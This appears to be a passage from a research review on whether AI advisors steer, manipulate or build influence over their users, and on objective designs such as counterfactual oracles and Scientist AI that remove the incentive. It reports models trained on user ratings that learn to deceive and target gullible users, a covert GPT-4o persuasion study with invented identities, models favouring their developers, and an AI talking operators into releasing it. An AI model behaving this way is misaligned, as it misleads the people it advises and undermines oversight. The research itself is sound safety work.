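- financial decisions: 28% with the helpful advisor, 61% with the covert objective, 60% with the tactics added
- emotional decisions: 13%, 42% and 42%

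The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for the helpful advisor in the financial scenarios. With either figure, a hidden objective raised harmful choices by roughly 25 to 35 percentage points. People also followed the helpful advisor, which moved them to the best option in 32% of financial cases, compared with about 5% for the other two advisors.

Most people who had talked to a manipulative advisor still called it helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% said so of the advisor with only a covert objective and 79% of the one that also had manipulative tactics, compared with 98% for the honest advisor. A company might notice this gap in satisfaction scores from thousands of users, but a single user's rating would reveal little. The tactics may have made the covert objective easier to detect. Without any prompting, 29% of people who met them in the financial scenarios mentioned signs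 of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the advisor with only a covert objective and none for the honest advisor. The tactics made hardly any difference to people's choices, so the advisor without them did about as much harm.

Nobody lost money in this experiment, and people may take more care when their own money is at stake. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, for good ethical reasons, and some of those people might have been easier to mislead. It is hard to say which matters more. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of which option was best, and that judgement is easier to accept for a made-up product than for a quarrel with a friend.

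### Real money

Two recent experiments on charitable giving used real money and had quite different results. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people each had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen human canvassers, from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

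In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told people in the first two groups whether their advisor was an AI or a human, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed it.

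Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was significant. Given these results, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1, so the study doesn't show that it had no effect. The lower average after AI advice fits Maier and colleagues' worry that an agreeable advisor can give people excuses for keeping the money. The study does rule out an increase as large, relative to the sum at stake, as the one Claude achieved for Save the Children.

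Participants still rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each scale. It wrote eight times as many words as they did and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. On this evidence, a trust questionnaire would be a poor way to estimate how often people follow advice. Maier's participants called the advice convincing but gave no more than people who had received no advice. The analysts let a coin toss decide most of their analysis but rarely mentioned the agent.

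Advice can still change what people do when something is at stake. Maier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. The advice in those experiments, and in the one for Save the Children, favoured a particular choice. Maier and colleagues told ChatGPT to discuss the donation and stay on topic, but did not give it a side to argue for. If an advisor slightly raises some people's donations and slightly lowers others', the average can stay the same.

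### Effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli argues that even if AI systems can beat champion debaters, we don't see the results in elections, advertising or fundraising. He writes that every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use these models, so any superhuman ability to persuade should be at work somewhere, but there is no evidence of it. In the subtitle on his own blog, he explains that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

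Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes a similar case. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign first has to get people's attention, which he considers the difficult part. Changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but the campaign saves only a quarter to a half because it still has to pay to reach readers.

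Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the lab results. Linch's best guess, based on an overall impression rather than a measurement, is that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention as well as winning arguments. Linch also thinks that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate their result on donations, because willingness to give a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of willingness to give more.

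One field experiment provides evidence to the contrary. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to Linch, the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The model had ranked at about the 78th when OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments it wrote in the style of that forum. The accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, since an AI that set out to gain influence illegitimately would presumably lie too. Experiments that require honesty could therefore underestimate what such a system could do. However, the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment avoided the problem of attention that Simon describes.

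The lack of visible effects is better evidence about campaigns than about advisors. Campaigns keep records and have strong reasons to find out what works, so someone would probably have noticed if AI had doubled their success rate. A company whose analysts all measure success the way their software suggests may never notice the software's influence, especially if the analysts believe they chose the measure themselves. An advisor also doesn't have to compete for attention, because the director starts the conversation every morning. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. The difficulty of getting people's attention may limit political persuasion outside the laboratory, but it can't protect these users much.

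### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how settled people's views were. Few analysts care much whether a fictional farm's yield is measured per hectare or relative to costs, but most people know roughly how much of £97 they would like to keep. In Maier's experiment, the amount people had in mind before the conversation was an excellent predictor of what they finally gave. People can still change an existing opinion, though. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who started out against a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to one of the human groups. Many of those opinions may have been weak, given for the first time in answer to a survey. The questions people bring to an advisor are also likely to be ones they haven't settled.

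The stakes were low in all of these experiments. If only one of some 420 entrants could win the £97 in the lottery, each person's decision involved about 23 pence on average, less than the £1 bonus. None of the experiments shows what people do when they would lose their job or savings if they made a mistake. They might check the advice more carefully, or they might follow it more closely because people least want to make hard decisions alone. The experiments don't give much reason to prefer either guess.

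Nearly all of these experiments also involved only one conversation. If the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a steady rate over ten months, it lost about 17% a month, so someone who had a similar conversation every month would still have over 80% of the last effect when the next one began. But the loss may be fastest in the first few weeks, and a tenth conversation on the same subject would surely add less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. This is the biggest gap between the experiments and Oberman's model, where the danger comes from a compliance rate that grows over a relationship. The analyst study gives a value of ε only at the start, so it doesn't show how fast ε would rise or fade.

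The fading doesn't matter for some decisions, because people act before it happens. The analysts, for example, delivered their recommendations at the end of the session. If an advisor persuades the director to sign a five-year contract on Tuesday, it makes no difference that he would have changed his mind by Friday. Persuasion that lasts an hour is of little use to a political campaign six months before an election, but it may be enough for an advisor whose reader acts the same day.

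Finally, the participants had volunteered for a study and talked to an advisor the researchers chose. People who consult an AI about a real problem usually want its advice, so they may follow it more often than someone who has to discuss a donation for a few minutes. But they can also leave, ask another system or go to a friend they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their persuaders were all strangers and that the AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders people already know. However, an AI that has given someone good advice for a year may also be a persuader they know.

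### Aims that researchers assigned

In every study here that found a large effect, the experimenters gave the AI its aim. They set the aim of the analysts' agent by coin toss, gave the AI hidden instructions in the experiment on harmful choices, and told the AI systems that argued about policies, candidates and Save the Children which side to support. Random aims are useful because they are unrelated to what is good for the person, so they are a fair stand-in for the aims of an advisor whose goals have gone wrong. These studies show how people respond to steering, but finding out whether an advisor would steer without instructions takes a different kind of experiment.

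The agents' aims were also narrow. An agent whose goal was crop yield per hectare gained nothing from the analyst's trust the following week, and none of the researchers asked an AI to make people more dependent on it. The agent in the analyst study was also instructed to back down when the data clearly contradicted it, so the 86% figure doesn't measure how many experts would have followed it when it was obviously wrong.

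Maier and colleagues come closest to showing what happens when nobody assigns an aim. They asked the same model directly, 20 times, how to split the £97, and each time it gave the whole sum to charity. But when people consulted it, it affirmed what they were planning to do in 87% of the conversations. When it suggested an amount at all, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors suggested. Anyone who had tested the model's preferences only in isolation would have wrongly expected it to press people to donate.

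## Whether real AI systems build influence over their users

In the experiments with assigned aims, researchers told the AI what to steer people towards. An AI could also start building influence without being told to. If its reward depends on what its users later do or say, it can score higher by serving them better or by changing them. Suppose a provider trains the director's advisor to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. The ratings go up if the advice improves, but also if the director becomes easier to please.

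Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender built to predict clicks can improve its predictions by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, instead of learning more about its readers. The incentive to cause such a shift may exist without the system ever acting on it, because the training method can hide the incentive. A method that rewards each output only for its immediate result hides any later gain, much as a discount factor of zero does.

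Krueger and colleagues showed that changing how agents are trained can reveal such an incentive. They built a simple game in which an agent can give up some reward now to get more in the next round. Ordinary training on immediate reward taught the agent not to do this. They then added an outer loop, which ran several agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents now often learned to give up immediate reward for the next round, although the reward for each action hadn't changed.

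AI companies run outer loops too. A provider might train a model on the immediate rating of each reply, but then keep whichever version brings the most customers back. That choice could favour a version that makes users rely on it, even if no reply was rewarded for doing so. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of effect by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news feed.

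Recommender systems already learn from what users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained on feedback from users of the video app Kuaishou. The system raised the time people spent in the app by about 0.3%. People may have stayed longer because the videos were better or because they found it harder to stop watching, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

### Training a model on its users' approval

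Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the mechanism on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in almost all of their scenarios. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models that also judged its replies from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues trained the model towards replies that got very good ratings and away from those that got very bad ones, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. They did this in four settings:

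| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
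| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, learned it as well.

At first, every simulated user gave good ratings to harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such "gameable" users to 2%. The model still learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions originally hinted at who was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target the gameable users without being told they were gullible.

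Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Encouragement earns a rating of 1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while careful advice earns 0 from everyone. A model that encourages everyone averages −0.96, one that encourages nobody averages 0, and one that encourages only the gameable users averages 0.02, the best possible score. Even this small share of users is therefore enough to make targeting them the highest-rated strategy. A company watching its overall ratings would hardly notice a gain of 0.02, but the gameable users would get completely different advice.

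Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training data. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, it reduced the harm in the therapy setting only slightly. However, it improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

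Another attempt used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched to a different kind of deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A reviewer could check a claimed booking against the airline's records, but a remark about the weather looks like ordinary advice.

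The model's behaviour needn't have involved any planning, because training started from random variation in its replies and strengthened whatever users rewarded. In the therapy setting, each conversation had only one reply, so a user's future dependence couldn't improve the model's ratings. In the smoking example, the model's first message changes what the user does, which changes the later rating. This comes closer to influence-seeking, but a model can also learn it through trial and error.

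Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often it proposed to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. The written reasoning could be evidence of strategy, but training had rewarded only the replies, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Williams and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning, in which the model finds a justification for whatever training has rewarded.

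The reliance model requires an advisor that will give up approval now to get more later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't clearly produce more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show a model building reliance over a long relationship.

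They had no real users either, but they cite work from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people rating them about factual and programming questions. Those raters were outside annotators. A model usually has no information about such annotators, so it can't tailor its deception to one person as it can with a regular user.

### One week of conversations with Claude

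More recent evidence comes from people using an AI for their own purposes. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read and classified each conversation. In a validation test, over 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

The classifiers checked whether a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write to a partner. Sharma and colleagues call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript usually doesn't show what the person did afterwards.

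Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

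Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In another 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

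Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential above average, even when they had already adopted a false belief. They gave ratings well below average only when they had made value judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. Training a model directly on these ratings would therefore discourage influence that users notice and regret, but not influence they never notice.

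AI companies usually train on more than raw ratings. They often use a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select one. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. The reward from this model is much less dangerous than the one in Williams's simulations, but it wouldn't correct the problem.

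In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or people becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

In these results, the user typically asked for a verdict or a script, Claude supplied it, and the user accepted it. A habit of giving people what they ask for explains this well enough, without assuming that Claude planned to gain influence. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed an advisor that slowly made someone more reliant over several months.

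### Attachment and compliance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, followed people for longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, or about two to three hours in total. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, along one direction to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each participant to a level of this adjustment, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory.

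Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, summarises the institute's findings from following people over time. Participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking models created the strongest attachment. A reviewer who looks for models that openly declare affection could therefore miss the ones people become most attached to. A provider that judges its model by how often people return would count the model as a success even if users enjoyed each visit less.

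Attachment gives an advisor more opportunities to influence someone, but it doesn't establish how much of its advice they follow. Someone can talk to a chatbot every evening and ignore its opinion on their mortgage, while the director may follow a model's financial advice without feeling anything for it. The researchers also set the level of relationship-seeking themselves, so the trial shows how people respond when a model seeks a relationship, not whether a model would seek one unprompted.

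*CoMPASS* (2026) addresses that question more directly by testing eight models as they are. Simulated users became increasingly attached over a conversation, and all eight models encouraged this at least occasionally. Some did so more often than others, which suggests that developers' choices late in training matter more than model size. Because the simulated users kept pushing for a closer relationship, the models' behavior looks more like reciprocation than an attempt to win users over.

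Users' attachment to a model can help keep it in service even if the model has no such aim. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies the Keep4o movement, a group of ChatGPT users who wanted OpenAI to keep its GPT-4o model in service. Such a campaign would help an AI that wanted to avoid replacement, but people also campaign to save discontinued cars and chocolate bars, so the campaign alone does not show that GPT-4o sought their support.

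### Advice that favours the model's side

If models do try to gain influence, their advice might favour themselves, their developers or AI in general. In 2026, several research groups tested for such biases. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether models push any views of their own. In *Advising or Convincing?*, they gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They first forced each model to pick a side. In new conversations, they then presented a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through.

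The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the side the model had picked, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. The models could have been neutral, because all six argued either side equally well when asked. On public policy, Grok 4.6 promoted its own side, three models mostly followed the user, and the other two usually reached no verdict.

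In the three models whose internals they could inspect, Pradhan and colleagues found a signal for whether the model agreed with the user. When they reversed this signal, two of the models reversed their advice. Expressing agreement or disagreement is therefore enough to explain the steering, without any calculation about future influence. The models also steered users towards their own side on 20 questions about how far to trust AI, but a model on the sceptical side would be steering its users towards relying on it less.

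Bias towards the developer is more directly self-serving. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourably a company's models treated its own stories, after allowing for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. On their scale, 0 means no bias and 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others:

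- xAI: 0.15
- DeepSeek: 0.08
- Anthropic: 0.05
- OpenAI: 0.04
- Alibaba, Meta and Google: no detectable bias

One of the most favourable replies concerned a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended keeping the subscription. That may well be sensible advice, and a reader couldn't tell from this reply alone whether it was biased, because the bias shows up only in a comparison of many answers.

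In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found similar biases in questions where the company should have made no difference. In one test, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment in one AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, a user was considering a better-paid but duller job and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving if the offer came from Anthropic than if the user already worked there.

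Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning about the bubble but rarely said the conflict had affected its estimate. Betley and colleagues note that many of the effects are small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

Some models also favour AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what business to start. About 75% of the lists included AI, usually in first place. That could be good advice, so the researchers compared the models' salary estimates with official US records. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas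 the real difference in pay was under 3%.

Finke and Casper offer three possible explanations for company bias. Developers might have trained it in deliberately, or it might be a side effect of, for example, having company documents in the training data. Or a model might have worked out that its developer's good reputation helps it survive or gain influence. They didn't test which is right. The third explanation would be the most worrying, but it fits the results least well. If protecting the developer were a useful step towards most goals, capable models in general should do it, but Google's don't. At the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. However, newer models may be better at recognising tests and behave differently in them.

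Models' enthusiasm for AI has an even simpler possible explanation, since they learn from an internet full of excitement about it. This enthusiasm also does little for the advisor's own power, because a student who takes a model's advice to study machine learning may end up working for a competitor of the model's developer.

None of these four studies tests directly for influence-seeking. A direct test would keep the decision the same and vary only what the model stands to gain. For example, the director could ask whether to dismiss the finance chief who checks the model's figures. In half the trials the model would be told that the company was about to stop using it, and in the other half that it would be advising the company for years. If it recommended dismissal more often when told it would stay, that would be evidence of planning for influence, because a general bias towards its developer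 or towards AI would affect both halves equally.

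## Goals and questions that give an advisor no reason to steer

An advisor has a reason to steer people only if steering them can raise its reward. In the examples so far it could, because the message changed what the reader did or felt, and the reward depended on the result. Several researchers have designed goals, or ways of asking questions, that remove at least one of these two conditions. A company using such a design would have less need to limit how closely its staff follow the advice, because the advisor would gain nothing from their obedience.

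### Reward only for unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an AI is arbitrarily intelligent and could send at least one message that would lead people to release it. Release would bring the AI the highest possible reward, so it would send such a message. Its operators could remove this incentive by switching it off before anyone reads the answer, but then no answer would earn a reward, and the AI would have no reason to give a good one.

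The *counterfactual oracle* restores that reason. Suppose the director asks for a forecast of next quarter's sales. With a small probability p, a random mechanism hides the forecast from everyone, an event called an *erasure*. An automatic system then waits for the quarter to end, compares the forecast with the actual sales and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the AI down with a reward of zero, and only then does the director read the forecast. The expected reward is therefore

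p × (average score of the forecast when nobody reads it)

Let the score be minus the squared error, and write o for the forecast. If sales in the erased cases average m with variance v, the average score is

−v − (m − o)²

The forecast affects only the second term, and the best choice is o = m. The director's reactions don't affect the reward, because the AI is rewarded only when the forecast is erased before anyone reads it. If the director reads a memo and is charmed into doubling the AI's computing budget, the AI gets no reward for it. In Oberman's mixture, the compliance rate is zero in every case where the AI can be rewarded. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the actual world next to one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the second world affects the reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence the first.

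The protection works only if the automatic judge is impossible to manipulate and nobody puts the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If someone did, the first oracle would forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

The director is also limited to questions that a machine can score without anyone reading the answer. To get a useful prediction of how a new supplier would perform, for example, the director would have to hire that supplier whenever the answer was erased, so that the prediction could be scored. The AI also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If the chance of erasure, p, is 1%, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) has erasures only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but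 the answers can be only as good as the AI's model of that world.

A bigger limitation is that the forecast predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors see a forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed about 23% below what the companies then earned. If the network had learned from published forecasts instead, it would have settled on 10.5 for this company, the only forecast that is still correct after investors read it.

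Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because people who have read the answer know that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. For warnings, though, it is useful to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. If the oracle forecasts on that premise that the company will run out of cash in March, the director wants to use the forecast to prevent it.

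### A short list of permitted answers

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people read every answer and the reward depends on what happens next, so the AI's answers can still affect its reward. But the AI can choose only from a list of answers that the designers consider safe, such as the names of ten suppliers. It therefore cannot send a message that would talk someone into releasing it.

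The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it. It works badly for stock tips, because if the director asks which share will rise most this week and thousands of investors follow the answer, the AI can name almost any small company and be right. Some questions also need an experiment before anyone can score the answer. To test whether the AI picks good research projects, a company could fund its choice and a random project from the same list, then reward the AI based on the difference in their results.

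The reward must cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise the AI could combine individually safe answers into a dangerous series. For example, each recommendation to drop a supplier might be sensible, while the whole series leaves the company dependent on one firm. Even small sets of answers can be combined in many ways. Two oracles that each choose among 32 answers can jointly produce 1,024 messages, and a single oracle that plans over 20 yes-or-no answers can produce more than a million sequences.

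A short list also does little to limit the damage from a single important decision. If the director asks whether to dismiss the finance chief who checks the model's figures, the model can do harm just by answering "yes".

### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, keep the AI's ordinary goal and subtract a penalty for its effect on everything else:

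U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The task score has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so the penalty for a large enough impact exceeds any possible gain in task score. R is measured against the world as it would have been if the AI had never been switched on. The AI's start depends on a signal with a tiny chance of failing, which gives that world definite probabilities.

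One version of R uses billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices in Shanghai and the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io. It measures how much the probabilities of their values differ depending on whether the AI is on. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these facts, so R would detect the takeover even if nobody had listed it as forbidden.

Advice is a hard case for this approach. Anyone who reads a coherent memo knows the AI is on, and news of the memo may spread and affect later decisions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they warn that the AI might do nothing at one setting and something dangerous at the next.

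Exempting the memo's contents from the penalty would remove an advisor's whole penalty, because the memo is its only way to change the world. The remaining penalty would block only routes that an advisor doesn't have.

A cleverer option puts a substitute in the box, such as a person or a program that picks one of a thousand stocks at random, to write the message whenever the AI fails to start. By itself this only motivates the AI to imitate the substitute, but the designers can limit the comparison to worlds where the owners later announce that the advice was good. The AI may then pick the winning stock far more often than chance, as long as the resulting world looks like one where a random tip happened to win. This works for outcomes that luck could plausibly have produced. However, a director who got rich on a random tip would also trust the box more afterwards, so the penalty wouldn't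 count that added trust as an impact.

Another proposal splits the advice between two AIs. For example, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so by that calculation a correct coordinate changes almost nothing, but with both coordinates the laser hits the asteroid. The method requires that neither AI observes the other at work, which would be hard to arrange for advisors that read the company's email.

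### An episode the reader can't leave

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe an AI that communicates with a person in a sealed room, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. The AI maximises only the rewards of the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Its messages can still change the world after the person leaves, but by then the AI has received its last reward for the episode, so gaining money or followers outside could not increase its reward.

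The sealed room goes further than the memory resets in Oberman's model because it prevents the results of acting on a message from affecting the rewards in the same session. Memory resets only shorten the relationship, so the director can still act on one message before the next arrives, and the results can affect the rewards in that session.

The AI can still earn a high reward by flattering, misleading or frightening the person in the room. A plan for reorganising the company earns the full reward if it looks brilliant to that person, whether or not it would work in practice. A director who carries out such a plan may ruin the company, even though the AI gains nothing from that.

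The AI must also learn that only events in the room affect its reward. Its experience might fit a false belief as well, such as that its reward depends on what a computer outside will later record. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter make the AI favour models of the world that need little memory, assuming that models in which outside events affect reward need more. They prove that the AI then stops seeking power outside the room and eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. But this holds only in the limit, so it offers little assurance about the early episodes.

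### Leaving the reader's mind out of the objective

Companies can't routinely isolate the people who act on an AI's advice. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) let people act normally but leave some of the AI's effects out of its objective. The designers mark parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, as *delicate*. The AI then maximises only the part of its effect on the reward that doesn't pass through anything delicate. To calculate this, the designers score each action as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have after a default action.

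In Oberman's main example, a reliance-building message lost the patient advisor 0.1 in approval at first and gained it 0.19 later. If the designers mark reliance as delicate, they calculate later approval using the reliance that would have followed a neutral message. This removes the 0.19 gain but not the 0.1 loss, so the advisor gives its best answer instead.

This objective gives the advisor no reason to avoid raising reliance, so reliance can still grow through good answers. As with a cap on changes in preferences, the designers also need a baseline that nobody can observe.

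Advice raises a further problem because it works only through the reader's mind. If the designers marked all of the director's beliefs as delicate, the advisor would get no credit for warning that a supplier was about to go bankrupt. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate informing the director from winning the director over, but a correct warning does both.

### Scientist AI

The previous designs take a system that maximises reward and ensure that influence doesn't increase its reward. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to train a system that never acquires such a goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and twelve co-authors, including Oberman, had proposed the system, called Scientist AI, earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents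 Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for the Predictor, the central component of its proposed system. The Predictor receives a statement and some context and returns a probability. Training pushes it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from fixed initial assumptions and a fixed body of evidence. The effects of its answers after release never enter the training signal, which rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, because engineers may not choose between versions of the Predictor by how each version's forecasts turned out after release.

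LawZero also wants to keep the Predictor from copying the aims of the people who wrote its training text. LawZero's system would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about the Earth, but leave open whether the claim is true. An ordinary language model learns to write persuasive memos, while the Predictor would have to explain why people write them.

Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry to define what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the future. Suppose a number moves up or down by one each round, and a published forecast of "up" makes a rise more likely. Swapping up and down everywhere gives a world just as probable as the original, so a predictor with no stake must give mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image situations. It can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, because the symmetry would require it to pull the number towards −5 as well. But it can pull the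 number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering.

Most of the progress in 2026 was theoretical. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, in March, and the safety argument followed in the summer. The research listed on LawZero's website in late November included experiments on existing language models but no trained Predictor. The safety argument specifies what the method for labelling claims must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. The plan also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a full-scale Predictor would be expensive to build.

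The argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several safeguards that a larger system needs.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A Predictor with no stake in the future still has to give an answer when several answers would come true. Heitzig traces this problem to a debate among economists that began in the 1920s, about whether a public prediction can be correct when the public reacts to it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction exists under fairly general conditions, though there may be more than one.

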